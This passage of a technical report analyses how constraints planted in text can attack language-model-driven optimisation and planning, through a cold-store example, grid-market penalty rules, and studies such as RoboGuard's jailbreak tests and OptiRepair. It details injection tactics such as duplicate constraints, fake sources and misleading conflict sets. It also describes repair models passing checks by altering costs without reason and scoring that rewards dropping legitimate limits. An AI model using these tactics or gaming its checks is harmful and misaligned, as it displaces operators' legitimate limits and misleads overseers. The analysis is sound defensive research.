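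The attacker could also hide a contradiction that is slow to detect behind one that is quick to detect. Suppose one document caps all 24 hours at 29.5 kW, so that the 24 caps conflict with the daily requirement, making a conflict of 25 constraints. Another notice requires exactly 101 kW from 101 ventilation fans, each of which draws either 2 kW or nothing. The solver detects the conflict over the caps almost immediately and reports that the problem is infeasible. But whenever the deletion filter then removes one of the 25 constraints, only the fan contradiction remains, and the solver has to search for it.

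*U-Examples* (2026) gives a general formula for the minimum number of steps in this search, for a problem that Jeroslow devised. With an odd number of yes-or-no variables, n, branching on one variable at a time takes at least 2^((n+1)/2) − 1 steps, so the fans are as hard as the 101 compressors described earlier. If each test had a one-minute limit, the filter would spend 25 minutes on the 25 constraints and label them all dubious. If it happened to test the fan constraint first, however, it would discard that constraint at once, because the caps would still conflict, and the remaining tests would be quick.

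As with the compressors, a commercial solver would probably catch this case before branching. To avoid that, the attacker would need less regular numbers and some knowledge of the solver. Nobody appears to have tried such an attack on a real pipeline. But a large industrial schedule may already be slow to diagnose, in which case an ordinary contradiction would be enough.

### What provenance labels add

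With provenance labels, the staff can see that the conflict is between the designers, the manager and a haulage firm. The labels also let the software test whole sources instead of single constraints. Chinneck suggests adding or dropping constraints in groups to save time, and a group could be all the constraints from one document. The two documents with hourly caps would then produce two conflicts, one between each document and the daily requirement, instead of nearly 17 million. With the invariants fixed, the deletion filter would need two tests instead of 48. An attacker could no longer add tests at this stage by putting more sentences into one document, but could still send more documents, so the software should group them by sender where it can.

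The software can also apply the additive method in order of authority. In the example with the haulier's minimum, it would test the invariants alone, then add the manager's constraints, then the haulier's. The problem would be feasible in the first two tests and infeasible in the third. These three tests are enough to show that the conflict depends on something the haulier sent, however many IISs there are. The method doesn't count how many conflicts each constraint appears in, so the manager's cap no longer looks uniquely responsible.

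This still doesn't prove that the haulier is wrong. The manager might have typed 30 instead of 40, and the haulier's request might be genuine. If an attacker has taken over the manager's account, the labels will show a hostile constraint as having the manager's authority, and the same three tests may make an honest haulier look suspect.

The software also needs to keep each label after its constraint expires. In the delayed contradiction described earlier, the notice's cap on the first hour has expired by the time the problem becomes infeasible, so no IIS of the second-hour problem can contain it. If the software had recorded which extracted constraints limited the first hour, the staff could trace the shortage back to the notice.

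### Setting a limit on diagnosis

Diagnosis needs a time limit separate from the solver's. Gurobi lets users set one, and if the search reaches the limit, the software returns the smallest infeasible set it has found so far and reports that the set may not be minimal. Even a list of 40 constraints is useful to someone who would otherwise have to check 4,000. Designers should also limit the total time spent on diagnosis each day, because an attacker can cause a new conflict in every planning round.

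The system shouldn't wait for the diagnosis before starting its fallback action, the action it takes when it has no valid plan by its deadline. An IIS doesn't specify how much power the cooling plant should use. With the manager's cap in force, the plant has to deliver at least 30 kilowatt-hours in the first hour, which takes 36 minutes at full power. If the plant stood idle for a 25-minute diagnosis, it could deliver only about 29 kilowatt-hours in that hour, and deleting the haulier's cap would no longer make the problem feasible. The software should run the diagnosis on a copy of the problem, on a separate processor if possible, while the plant keeps cooling.

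## Which constraint should give way, and can an attacker influence the choice?

In the cold store, three constraints conflict: the goods' need for 60 kilowatt-hours of cooling, the manager's cap (p2 ≤ 30) and the haulier's cap (p1 ≤ 20). The cooling requirement must always hold, so it should stay a hard constraint. Vemprala and Kapoor's robots crashed into obstacles because their planners could trade collisions off against other objectives. One or both of the caps must therefore be relaxed, by 10 kW in total. If the system drops the manager's legitimate cap and keeps the haulier's hostile one, the attacker has achieved what is called displacement.

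### Four rules for one conflict

As before, F is the set of plans that satisfy the invariants. Each extracted constraint has the form g_i(x) ≤ 0. For the manager's cap, g(x) is p2 − 30.

The simplest rule removes as few extracted constraints as possible. In the cold store, removing either cap makes the problem feasible, so the rule does not determine which one to remove. It can also be slow on large problems, because the solver has to decide whether to keep each constraint.

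Least weighted slack keeps all the constraints but lets the plan exceed them at a price. The solver's task is to

minimise Σ w_i s_i, subject to x ∈ F, g_i(x) ≤ s_i and s_i ≥ 0,

where s_i is the slack on constraint i and w_i is its weight. In the cold store, the two slacks must add up to at least 10. With equal weights, the plan (20, 40), which breaks only the manager's cap, costs the same as (30, 30), which breaks only the haulier's. Every plan between them costs the same too.

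Priority-ordered relaxation sorts the constraints into ranks and solves one problem per rank. The solver first computes the smallest total violation of the top-ranked constraints, ignoring all the others. It then fixes that total and minimises the violation of the next rank, and so on. If the manager outranks the haulier, the solver can meet the manager's cap in full in the first step. In the second step, it must relax the haulier's cap by 10 kW, which leads to (30, 30).

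An admission test checks the constraints in a fixed order, which can be by arrival or by authority. It accepts a constraint only if some plan satisfies it together with the invariants and every constraint accepted so far. Otherwise it drops the constraint entirely.

The table shows which cap gives way if the haulier sends p1 ≤ 20 once after the manager's note, sends it twice, rewrites it as 2·p1 ≤ 40, or sends it before the manager's note.

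| Rule | Sent once | Sent twice | Rewritten | Sent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest removed | Either | Manager's | Either | Either |
| Least slack, equal weights | Either | Manager's | Manager's | Either |
| Admission by arrival | Haulier's | Haulier's | Haulier's | Manager's |
| Admission by authority | Haulier's | Haulier's | Haulier's | Haulier's |
| Priority-ordered by authority | Haulier's | Haulier's | Haulier's | Haulier's |

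Sending the haulier's cap twice works against the first rule because the system would have to remove both copies to keep the manager's cap, but only one constraint to keep the haulier's. It also works against least slack, because exceeding both copies by 10 kW adds 20 kW of slack, while exceeding the manager's cap by 10 kW adds only 10 kW.

Rewriting the cap has the same effect on the slack. The inequalities p1 ≤ 20 and 2·p1 ≤ 40 allow the same plans, but p1 = 30 violates the first by 10 and the second by 20. An admission test ignores this difference because it checks only whether a plan exists. Its weakness is that the result depends on the order in which it considers the constraints, as the table's last column shows.

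Some designers penalise the square of each slack, which spreads a violation over several constraints. With equal weights, the solver would exceed each cap by 5 kW and return (25, 35). The attacker then gets half the reduction it wanted without exaggerating, and can get more by exaggerating. If the haulier asks for p1 ≤ 0, the caps fall 30 kW short and the solver exceeds each by 15 kW, so the second hour runs at 45 kW instead of the manager's cap of 30 kW.

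### Repairing the weights

Normalising the constraints stops the rewriting trick. The software divides each inequality by the size of its coefficients, so 2·p1 ≤ 40 becomes p1 ≤ 20 again. It can then merge exact duplicates and keep only the lowest cap when one source has sent several on the same quantity.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove. Suppose the haulier sends p1 ≤ 20 and also p1 + 0.01·p2 ≤ 20.4. The second constraint has different coefficients, so neither normalising nor merging removes it. The plan (20, 40) satisfies both and incurs only a penalty of 10 for breaking the manager's cap. The plan (30, 30) breaks the haulier's two constraints by 10 and 9.9, so its penalty is almost twice as large. A template that allows only caps on a single hour would block this, but systems that accept more varied constraints need a way to decide when two constraints are effectively the same.

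Participants in the Texas electricity market have argued for more than a year over which constraint should give way, though no attacker is involved. The market's operator, ERCOT, dispatches generators with software that can overload a power line if avoiding the overload costs too much. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) limits the cost the software can incur to remove one megawatt of overload. The limit is $3,500 for lines of 100 to 200 kilovolts.

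The same line can appear in several constraints, one for each equipment failure that would overload it. On the morning of 19 February 2025, eight constraints on two lines were active at once, and all had reached the maximum penalty of $3,500. These penalties added up, and the electricity price at one location reached $24,480.85 per megawatt-hour. Holt (2025), in *NPRR Comments*, calculated that a single constraint per line would have reduced the price to $9,312.80.

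Under ERCOT's procedure, if the constraints on a line had "nearly identical" shift factors, operators were supposed to activate only one of the most limiting. A shift factor is the share of a generator's extra output that flows over the line. ERCOT's screening tool treated factors within 2% of each other as nearly identical, but by Holt's calculation that threshold would have changed nothing that morning. Holt proposed 5%, after other companies had worried about the effects of an earlier 10% proposal. Even 5% looks too narrow for the example, because the $9,312.80 figure leaves out two constraints whose factors differed by 11.2% from the most important one. Including them would have raised the price to about $14,000.

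Writing for the market's independent monitor, Reimers (2026) argued in *NPRR Comments* that activating redundant constraints effectively overrides the maximum penalty, because their prices add up. The haulier's duplicates have the same effect on the cold store's weights. But Reimers also noted that similar constraints can represent separate risks, so operators may be right to activate several.

The version that went forward drops the similarity threshold. According to ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026), it covers constraints that are loaded to at least 98% and are on the same line or on lines connected in series. If every generator affects them in the same direction, operators should activate only the one with the highest overload. Some market participants objected to losing the "nearly identical" test. ERCOT's *Align Protocols to Constraint Activation Procedure* (2025) records that the board recommended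 the change in September 2026. The state regulator had not decided by late November.

An attacker could evade a fixed similarity threshold by writing constraints that differ by slightly more than the threshold. A broader rule catches more of them but can also merge constraints that belong to different people. Suppose the manager caps the first hour at 40 kW and the haulier caps it at 20 kW. If the software keeps only the lower cap and later relaxes it, the manager's cap no longer applies and the plant could run at 50 kW. The software should therefore merge constraints only when they come from the same source.

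### One budget per source

Designers can also give each source a fixed total weight to divide among its constraints. If the haulier has a total weight of 1 and sends ten versions of the same cap, each has a weight of 0.1, and breaking all ten adds about the same penalty as breaking a single cap with a weight of 1. This handles near-duplicates without having to test constraints for similarity.

However, the budget penalises sources with many legitimate requirements. Suppose the manager has a budget of 10 and caps the power in each of the next 24 hours. Each cap then has a weight of about 0.42. A haulier with a budget of 1 who sends a single cap can give it a weight of 1, which outweighs any one of the manager's caps. The software could avoid this by giving the manager a fixed weight per constraint and applying budgets only to outside sources.

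False sources are a more serious problem. If the manager's cap has a weight of 10, eleven haulage firms with a budget of 1 each can outweigh it, and an attacker may need only eleven email accounts to pose as eleven firms. If all hauliers share one budget, they can no longer outweigh the manager, but every false firm reduces the weight of the honest ones. Budgets therefore work best when new sources are hard to create, for example if the cold store accepts notices only from firms with a signed contract.

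Weights that change over time can also give an attacker influence. In Texas, if the dispatch software repeatedly fails to resolve an overload, ERCOT can lower the maximum penalty for that constraint to as little as $2,000 per megawatt. This makes sense in a market, where a high price that cannot fix the overload only costs customers money. In the cold store, a similar rule would let an attacker weaken the manager's cap by creating a conflict with it every day.

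### How large does a penalty have to be?

Softening a constraint can lead the solver to violate it even when there is no conflict. Suppose electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour in the first hour and €0.10 in the second, so each kilowatt-hour moved to the second hour saves €0.20. If the penalty for exceeding the manager's cap is €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the solver will run the plant at 50 kW in the second hour, although (30, 30) is a valid plan. With any penalty above €0.20, it will stay within the cap.

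Control engineers call a penalty exact if the solver breaks the soft constraint only when the other constraints can't be met otherwise. To be exact, the penalty has to exceed the constraint's multiplier, the amount the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser (€0.20 here). Squared penalties are never exact in this example, because a small enough violation always saves more than it costs. With a penalty of €1 times the square of the slack, the solver would still exceed the cap by 0.1 kW.

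Predictive controllers often keep equipment limits hard, since a motor can't exceed its maximum power, and soften limits on measured quantities such as temperature, which a disturbance could push out of range. An exact penalty makes the controller behave as if the soft limits were hard whenever it can meet them.

An exact penalty can stop being exact if text can change the objective. Suppose the penalty is €0.40 and an attacker plants a notice that the first-hour price has doubled to €0.60. Moving a kilowatt-hour now appears to save €0.50, more than the penalty, so the solver breaks the manager's cap and reports an optimal plan. Designers can avoid this by minimising violations first and costs afterwards, as priority-ordered relaxation does.

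The real-time penalties in Texas are deliberately too low to be exact. Suppose two generators have shift factors that differ by 0.02. Moving 1 MW of output from one to the other relieves the line by only 0.02 MW, so relieving it by 1 MW requires moving 50 MW. If the generators' offers differ by $70 per megawatt-hour, that costs $3,500, the most the software will spend per megawatt of relief on a line of 100 to 200 kilovolts. If the offers differ by more, the software leaves the line overloaded. ERCOT's operators may then switch lines, start more generators or prepare to disconnect customers.

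Higher penalties would resolve more overloads but could cause extreme prices. ERCOT calculates that with the same 2% difference, the penalty would have to be $100,000 per megawatt for the software to use a generator that charges $2,000 per megawatt-hour. If the overload still could not be resolved, that one constraint would add $50,000 per megawatt-hour to the price at some locations. Penalties in the day-ahead market are much higher, from $300,000 for the lowest-voltage lines to $5 million for a mismatch between supply and demand, because ERCOT's rules require day-ahead plans to respect line limits.

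### Can weights imitate a ranking?

Australia's market operator, AEMO, ranks constraints by assigning very large penalties for violating them. Its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) gives each type of constraint a factor, which the dispatch software multiplies by the market price cap and the size of the violation in megawatts to get the penalty. AEMO sets most penalties above the price cap so that the software uses every available generator, whatever its price, before it violates a constraint. AEMC, which makes the market's rules, set the cap at A$23,200 per megawatt-hour for the year to June 2027. The table combines that cap with some of the 2024 factors.

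| Constraint | Factor | Penalty (A$ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A unit that is out of service stays at zero | 1,160 | 26,912,000 |
| AEMO's order to a generator for system security | 755 | 17,516,000 |
| Fixed output declared by a generator's owner | 380 | 8,816,000 |
| Network limits that protect equipment | 360 | 8,352,000 |
| Supply matches demand | 150 | 3,480,000 |
| Thermal limits that keep a safety margin | 30 | 696,000 |
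| Gradual change before a planned outage (lowest value) | 0.0002 | 4.64 |

The software will therefore give up a safety margin before it disconnects customers, and disconnect customers before it risks damaging equipment. AEMO has updated the schedule since 2024. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces a notice that added a factor of 3 for a new constraint on minimum system load, and AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists a newer version from December 2025.

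AEMO can also keep these penalties out of electricity prices. If a constraint is still violated, the operator can loosen its limit and run the software again, so that the violation no longer contributes to the price. But in Texas, the penalties feed directly into what customers pay.

Penalties of this kind can add up, so several low-ranked constraints may outweigh a higher-ranked one. AEMO chose some factors to prevent this. Its order to a generator for system security has a factor of 755 because it may conflict with both the owner's fixed output (380) and the generator's declared maximum (370), which total 750. Five reserve services that help when supply falls short have a combined factor of 37. The factor for matching supply with demand is 150, just above four times 37, so the software can give up all five services at four generators before it disconnects customers. With a fifth generator,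 the reserve factors would total 185, and disconnecting customers would carry the smaller penalty if the violations were of equal size.

AEMO does not guard against every such sum. To keep the factors small, it ignores the cumulative effect of the reserve requirements for one group of constraints, those concerning mandatory restrictions on electricity. AEMO explains that the two are unlikely to conflict because the restrictions usually apply when demand is high, while the reserve problem usually arises when demand is low. That is reasonable when conflicts happen by chance, but an attacker would look for the unlikely combination.

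In a system that accepts constraints from outsiders, designers cannot calculate a safe factor in advance. If each hostile constraint has a weight of 1 and conflicts directly with the manager's cap, giving the cap a weight of 1,000 protects it only until the attacker sends 1,000 constraints. AEMO can rely on penalties because it controls which types of constraint exist and knows roughly how many can conflict.

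### Ranking by authority

Priority-ordered relaxation removes this dependence on numbers. In the cold store, the solver calculates the smallest possible violation of the manager's constraints before it processes any of the haulier's, so the number and scaling of the haulier's constraints don't affect that result.

This protection has one gap. Suppose the manager lowers the second-hour cap to 25 kW, and a deputy of the same rank caps the first hour at 25 kW. The plan must exceed these caps by 10 kW in total, and the solver can divide the excess between them in any way. If the haulier also asks for p1 ≤ 25, the solver can satisfy that request at the next step by putting the whole 10 kW on the manager's cap. The total violation at the top rank is unchanged, but the haulier has determined whose cap is exceeded. To prevent this, the software should decide how to divide the excess within a rank,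 for instance 5 kW on each cap, and fix each slack at its value before moving to the next rank.

An admission test in order of authority also protects the manager's cap, but once it rejects the haulier's p1 ≤ 20, that request no longer limits the solver, which can choose (50, 10). Priority-ordered relaxation stays as close to the haulier's cap as the manager's allows, which gives (30, 30). This is better if the haulier is honest, but it also lets a hostile cap affect the plan. When electricity costs €0.10 in the first hour and €0.30 in the second, (50, 10) costs €8 and (30, 30) costs €12, so the attacker raises the bill by half without causing an outage.

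The admission test must also restart from the highest-authority constraint each time a new one arrives. Otherwise an attacker's cap that the software accepted overnight would block the manager's request in the morning, even though the manager has more authority.

Under ranking by authority, the more senior source wins even when a junior source is right. A haulier might correctly report that work on the loading dock's circuit limits the plant to 20 kW in the first hour. The manager's cap would still prevail, even if it were only a preference, and the plant would receive a plan it cannot carry out. AEMO mostly ranks constraints by what they protect, which avoids some of these mistakes but requires trust in what people declare. A generator's owner can fix a unit's output for technical reasons, and this constraint has a higher factor than matching supply with demand, but the ranking includes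 no check that the reason is genuine. A cold store that ranked claims about equipment above preferences would need to verify those claims separately, or attackers would describe every hostile cap as an equipment limit.

### Conflicts within one rank

Ranking constraints by authority doesn't resolve a conflict between two hauliers with equal authority. The manager's cap leaves the cold store 20 kilowatt-hours for new loads. Suppose an honest firm declares a load that needs 15 and a hostile firm declares one that needs 20. The store can't accept both in full.

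If the software admits loads in the order their notices arrive, the hostile firm can get the honest firm's lorry turned away by sending its notice first. A random order would give each firm an even chance, but an attacker posing as nine firms would reduce the honest firm's chance of coming first to one in ten.

The software could instead share out the 20 kilowatt-hours. If it does so in proportion to each firm's request, the honest firm gets about 8.6, and the attacker can reduce that to 3 by asking for 85. Equal shares remove the benefit of exaggerating, because each firm gets 10 however much the attacker requests. But an attacker who poses as nine firms can still reduce the honest firm's share to 2.

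All of these rules fail if an attacker can easily create false sources, so the cold store has to limit who can send notices. It could also reserve capacity for deliveries that it booked in advance. An attacker who takes over the manager's account causes the same problem with notices of the highest rank.

### When is a solution guaranteed to exist?

Whichever of these rules the designers choose, they can guarantee that the problem stays feasible. This requires two conditions:

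- At least one plan satisfies all the fixed invariants.
- The software either gives an extracted constraint unlimited slack, or makes it hard only after confirming that some plan satisfies it together with the invariants and every hard constraint admitted so far.

The proof starts from the first condition, which guarantees a plan before the software admits any constraint. Each admission leaves at least one plan, because the test requires it, so after the last admission some plan x satisfies the invariants and all the hard extracted constraints. For each constraint with slack, set s_i to g_i(x) if that is positive and to zero otherwise. With these slacks, x satisfies every constraint in the problem.

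The slack has to be unlimited. If the designers let the plan exceed each cap by at most 4 kW, the manager's and the haulier's caps become 34 kW and 24 kW, which allow only 58 kilowatt-hours, and the problem is infeasible again. The constraints must also produce ordinary numbers, and Wong and colleagues' attacks show that they don't always do so.

The guarantee ensures that a plan exists but doesn't determine who benefits from it. An admission test applied in order of arrival meets both conditions and still lets the haulier displace the manager, as does a least-slack rule when constraints are duplicated. A system can therefore be fully available while doing exactly what the attacker wants within the invariants.

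The guarantee also does not limit how long the solver takes. The software can reject any constraint whose admission test times out, because a constraint it never admits cannot make the problem infeasible. But if the software tests constraints in order of arrival, an attacker could send a complicated constraint first so that the test of the manager's request times out. Testing the manager's request first avoids this.

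Each successful admission test also produces a plan that satisfies everything admitted so far. If the software stores this plan, it can use it when the final optimisation runs out of time. The plan may be expensive or ignore many soft constraints, but the plant can carry it out.

Finally, the guarantee applies to one problem at a time. When the one-hour planner described earlier accepts p1 ≤ 5, the first condition fails for the second hour, and relaxing extracted constraints cannot fix that failure.

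### A two-rank system for robots

RoboGuard ranks safety rules above the user's wishes in robots that plan with a language model. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

The designers write general rules in ordinary language, such as a rule against harming people. A separate language model, which is not given the user's prompt, uses a map of the robot's surroundings to translate these rules into precise conditions. The conditions are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of actions. For example, a condition might forbid the robot from driving to a region where a person is standing. A conventional program then checks each step of the proposed plan against those conditions.

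Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and searching for a weapon. They ran ten versions of each request in three types of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it. When the attacker could practise on the protected robot, success ranged from 2.5% if it had access only to inputs and outputs to 5.2% if it also had access to the map and the internal conditions. In tests on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

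In one set of environments, removing the protected language model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the researchers also made the model's output more random. Most failures occurred because the model missed a condition, for instance by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon.

The RoboGuard paper describes the system as following the proposed plan as closely as safety allows, but the published algorithm is all-or-nothing. If the plan meets every safety condition, the algorithm returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns only the safety conditions and discards the whole plan, including any harmless steps. In the cold store, this would discard the manager's cap because the haulier's made the plan invalid. An attacker who can add one forbidden step to a legitimate plan could therefore stop the robot from doing its job.

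The experiments did not test this, because the safe tasks, all of which RoboGuard allowed, contained no hostile steps. A version of RoboGuard that tested each requested step in order of authority could keep more of the plan, although some steps are useless or dangerous without the ones before them.

RoboGuard also gives its highest rank to conditions written by a language model. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always meets those conditions, but they acknowledge that safety depends on an accurate map. Availability also depends on the map, because if an attacker could place a false hazard in every region, the model might correctly apply its rules and forbid the robot from going anywhere. RoboGuard treats these extracted constraints as fixed invariants, so no relaxation rule would remove them.

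## Should a language model choose the repair?

The relaxation rules described so far treat every extracted constraint as accurate. Suppose the language model misreads the manager's cap of 30 kW as 13 kW, and an honest haulier asks for no more than 40 kW in the first hour. The two caps now allow only 53 kilowatt-hours, so the problem is infeasible. Ranking by authority keeps the misread figure and relaxes the haulier's request. A language model that reread the manager's note could restore the 30 kW cap and remove the conflict.

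This is a good reason to use a language model for repairs, and several recent systems do. But a model that can correct a constraint can also weaken or delete one, and it may choose which to change after reading the attacker's text.

### Sending the problem back

The simplest approach is to have the model try again. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an open-source system that interviews a business user, collects the data and has a language model write a program to build and solve the optimisation problem. If the program crashes, or the solver finds the problem infeasible or unbounded, the software returns the error and the old program to the model, which writes a new one. The user sets the maximum number of attempts. According to Xie, one or two retries resolve most failures.

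Retries work when the language model caused the failure, for instance by getting a bound wrong. Xie acknowledges they are counterproductive when the requirements themselves contradict each other, because no faithful rewrite can then have a solution. The loop uses up its attempts and ends in a failure that the software could have diagnosed at the start. On a benchmark of 100 industrial problems, ORPilot averaged 31 seconds per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about seven minutes with DeepSeek-Reasoner. Four runs at the slower speed would take nearly half of the cold store's planning hour.

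Running out of attempts may be better than a successful retry, because the easiest way for the model to produce a version the solver can solve might be to leave out the manager's cap. ORPilot doesn't check an optimal plan against the user's requirements. On the three benchmarks Xie used, most of its wrong answers came from programs that the solver solved normally, so they never triggered a retry. Early experiments with a second language model as a checker suggested that it would do more harm than good without careful tuning. A checker can also reject a correct plan and trigger a rewrite that spoils it.

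For future versions, Xie proposes a small classifier to decide whether the model made a mistake or the requirements really conflict. If they conflict, the system would stop retrying, find an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) and explain it to the user in ordinary language. The haulier's hostile cap, p1 ≤ 20, counts as a real conflict because the model extracted exactly what the delivery notice said. The manager would learn which limits clashed, but the plant would still have no plan. An attacker might also be able to influence the classifier, since Xie suggests that its inputs include features that a language model extracts from the text.

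### Repairing deliberately broken problems

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested how well language models repair infeasible problems. The test problems were linear programs that plan orders and stock for supply chains of two to five stages, from factory to retailer. Every program had a solution until software planted one of ten kinds of error. The error might cut the retailer's ordering capacity to less than a tenth of average demand, reverse a sign, or add a minimum order that exceeded the factory's supply. Nine of the ten kinds made the problem infeasible. The other distorted the storage costs, so the solver still found a plan, but one that made little commercial sense. Before planting an error, the software tightened other limits so that the problem had no slack to absorb it.

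The language model under test receives a description of the intended supply chain, the current program, the solver's status and an IIS. The IIS contained about 12 constraints on average. The model can request further diagnosis, relax or drop a constraint, or change a bound, a limit or a cost. The solver runs again after each change, and the model has 20 steps to make the problem feasible.

Once the repair succeeds, the software applies up to five checks from inventory theory, depending on the type of error. They test, for example, whether orders swing wildly from one period to the next and whether costs match the specification. If a check fails, the model gets up to three more rounds to fix the plan.

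Ao and colleagues tested 22 general-purpose models on 284 problems. They also trained small models with 8 billion parameters specifically for these repairs.

| Model | Made the problem feasible | Feasible and passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 general models | 27.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.2% |
| Trained models based on Llama 3.1 | 97.2% | 80.3% |
| Trained models based on Qwen3 | 97.2% | 81.7% |

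The average for the general models overstates their ability to repair infeasible problems, because 30 of the 284 problems had the cost error and were feasible from the start. If all 30 count as successes, the general models repaired only about 19% of the infeasible problems. Newer models would probably do better. Advice in the prompt did not reliably help. Hints about supply chains raised Claude Opus 4.5's full success rate by 7.4 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.2's by 24.1.

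About one in four of the general models' feasible repairs failed the later checks. Three models account for much of this, because they didn't follow the required output format. Among the other 19, about one in eight feasible repairs failed. About one in six failed for the trained Qwen3 models, so training made feasible repairs far more common but no more reliable.

A worked example shows how a repair can satisfy the checks without being right. The planted error is a capacity limit that is too low, and the model raises it. The software then flags that stock is building up at the retailer, where storage costs $8 a unit, instead of at the warehouse, where it costs $3. The model changes the retailer's cost to $3, although the example gives no reason to think $8 was wrong, and the plan passes.

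The models did best when the IIS pointed directly at the error. GPT-5.2 fully repaired 73% of problems with an impossible stock balance, but only 7% of those with inflated demand, where the IIS is misleading. An attacker can make an IIS misleading on purpose, as the haulier did by adding a second conflict that made the manager's cap look responsible.

Of the planted errors, the excessive minimum order is most like an injected constraint. GPT-5.2 fully repaired 57% of these cases, and the trained Qwen3 models repaired 96%. But in these tests the description of the supply chain is trustworthy, and the planted error contradicts it. In the cold store, the delivery notice is part of the description, so a model that compares the constraints with the text will find support for both the manager's cap and the haulier's.

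The scoring doesn't distinguish between them either. Ao and colleagues award 150 points for a feasible plan that passes the checks, 75 for a feasible plan that fails them, and −50 if the problem stays infeasible. Dropping the manager's cap would earn at least 75 points, and probably 150, because a plan such as (20, 40) cools the goods adequately. In training, they also penalised changes to constraints outside the IIS, but that penalty wouldn't apply to the manager's cap, which is inside it.

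### Repairs that damage correct work

A repair model can also introduce errors into a correct problem. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to translate written problems into formal specifications for logic, constraint-programming and planning software. In one set-up, the same model then reviewed its work and rewrote whatever it flagged as wrong. This broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, and it broke more specifications than it fixed.

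The proposed alternative, DRAGO, uses ordinary code to find errors and gives the language model specific findings to act on. It broke 1.3% of the correct specifications. Both percentages appear to cover only the logic and planning tests. Self-review did less harm in constraint programming, which is closer to the cold store's problem. Over five runs with two Claude models, self-review fixed 282 constraint programming specifications and broke 61, while DRAGO fixed 401 and broke 30.

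DRAGO diagnoses an infeasible problem by removing blocks of constraints one at a time, much like a deletion filter. In one test, a bus timetable had to cover work items 1 to 24, but the data contained only items 0 to 23, with 0 as a placeholder. In its own review, the model identified the zero as the cause, but the problem was still infeasible after its repair. DRAGO showed that the problem became feasible without the coverage rule, and it reported the range of the data. The model then limited the rule to items that existed, and the solver found a correct timetable.

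The software also decides whether to keep each rewrite. A rewrite must run and reduce the number of serious findings. For planning problems, it also can't reduce the number of goals, so the model can't make a problem solvable by dropping some of them. In the logic tests with the Claude models, this gate rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have spoiled a correct answer. Both parts of the method matter. Adding the gate to self-review improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on average, while removing it from DRAGO lowered accuracy by 5.1 points in logic and 1.8 in constraint programming.

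These results are the best evidence that ordinary code should control a language model's repairs. But DRAGO checks for translation mistakes, and the haulier's cap is a correct translation of a hostile sentence. The deletion test would flag the haulier's cap, the manager's cap and the cooling requirement equally. In constraint programming, the gate counts a change from infeasible to feasible as progress, whichever constraint the model removed.

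Vaccarino and colleagues identify another weakness that would help the attacker. If a specification omits a requirement but still runs normally, DRAGO has no failure to investigate. In one logic problem, the text said there were six types of wild turkey and ruled out five for a particular bird. The model never wrote down that every wild turkey must be one of the six, so the logic solver couldn't identify the bird's type, and none of DRAGO's checks found the omission. A specification that omitted a manager's cap would also appear normal, because the solver would return an optimal plan.

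A rule against reducing the number of constraints wouldn't be enough to protect the cap, because the model could keep the constraint and raise its limit from 30 kW to 40 kW.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Some systems let a person decide what can change. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about an existing optimisation model. If the problem is infeasible, the user can ask how far particular limits would have to move. The software adds slack to those limits alone, and the solver minimises the total adjustment. In one example, the user asks about production capacities and learns that the first facility needs at least 50 more units.

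Chen and colleagues prefer this to removing constraints, because constraints usually represent something real. They give the example of a chemical plant that can't reach 99% purity with its current resources. Improving the chemical reaction may be impractical, but the plant might be able to negotiate a lower purity with its customers. The mathematics can't determine which of these changes is possible.

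In the cold store, the manager could ask how far either the haulier's cap or the second-hour cap would have to rise, and the answer would be 10 kW in both cases. A manager who didn't know that the haulier's cap came from a delivery notice might relax their own cap instead. So the software should show the source of each conflicting constraint before it asks for a decision. It should build that message from the solver's output and the provenance labels, because planted text could distort a language model's summary.

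The software could instead offer a choice of complete repairs, such as raising the haulier's cap by 10 kW, raising the manager's by 10 kW, or raising each by 5 kW. This is easier for someone with no knowledge of optimisation. But an attacker can create far too many repairs to list, so the software would have to decide which few to show. If it listed the repairs that changed the fewest constraints first, the haulier's second notice from the earlier example would move raising the manager's cap to the top of the list.

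Any system that waits for a person also fails if nobody answers. An attacker could send the notice at night, or cause so many conflicts that the manager starts approving repairs without reading them.

### Giving the model a smaller choice

The drone planner in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a much narrower role. It translates a spoken-style instruction into formal conditions on where the drone must be and when, and a solver then looks for a flight path that meets them. If none exists, the solver returns an IIS, and the software traces each conflict back to part of the instruction.

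For each conflict, the model chooses to relax either the timing or the condition on the drone's position, but not both. If the drone can't reach a rooftop within 20 seconds, for example, it could arrive later or stop short of the roof. The solver, not the model, sets the amount by adding slack of the chosen kind and minimising a weighted total of the violations along with the flight cost. The software never gives the model the option to relax a safety condition, such as avoiding an obstacle or a no-fly zone.

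Ping and colleagues involve the model because the smallest numerical change may not be the one the user would prefer. A user who wants a package on a particular roof may not mind if it arrives a few seconds late. The model rereads the original instruction to judge which change the user would prefer.

The table compares how much these systems leave to the language model.

| System | Who chooses what to change | Who sets the amount | Main restriction |
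|---|---|---|---|
| ORPilot | Language model | Language model | Number of retries |
| OptiRepair | Language model | Language model | 20 steps, then checks on the plan |
| DRAGO | Language model, guided by code | Language model | Code can reject the rewrite |
| Drone planner | Language model, from two options | Solver | Safety conditions can't change |
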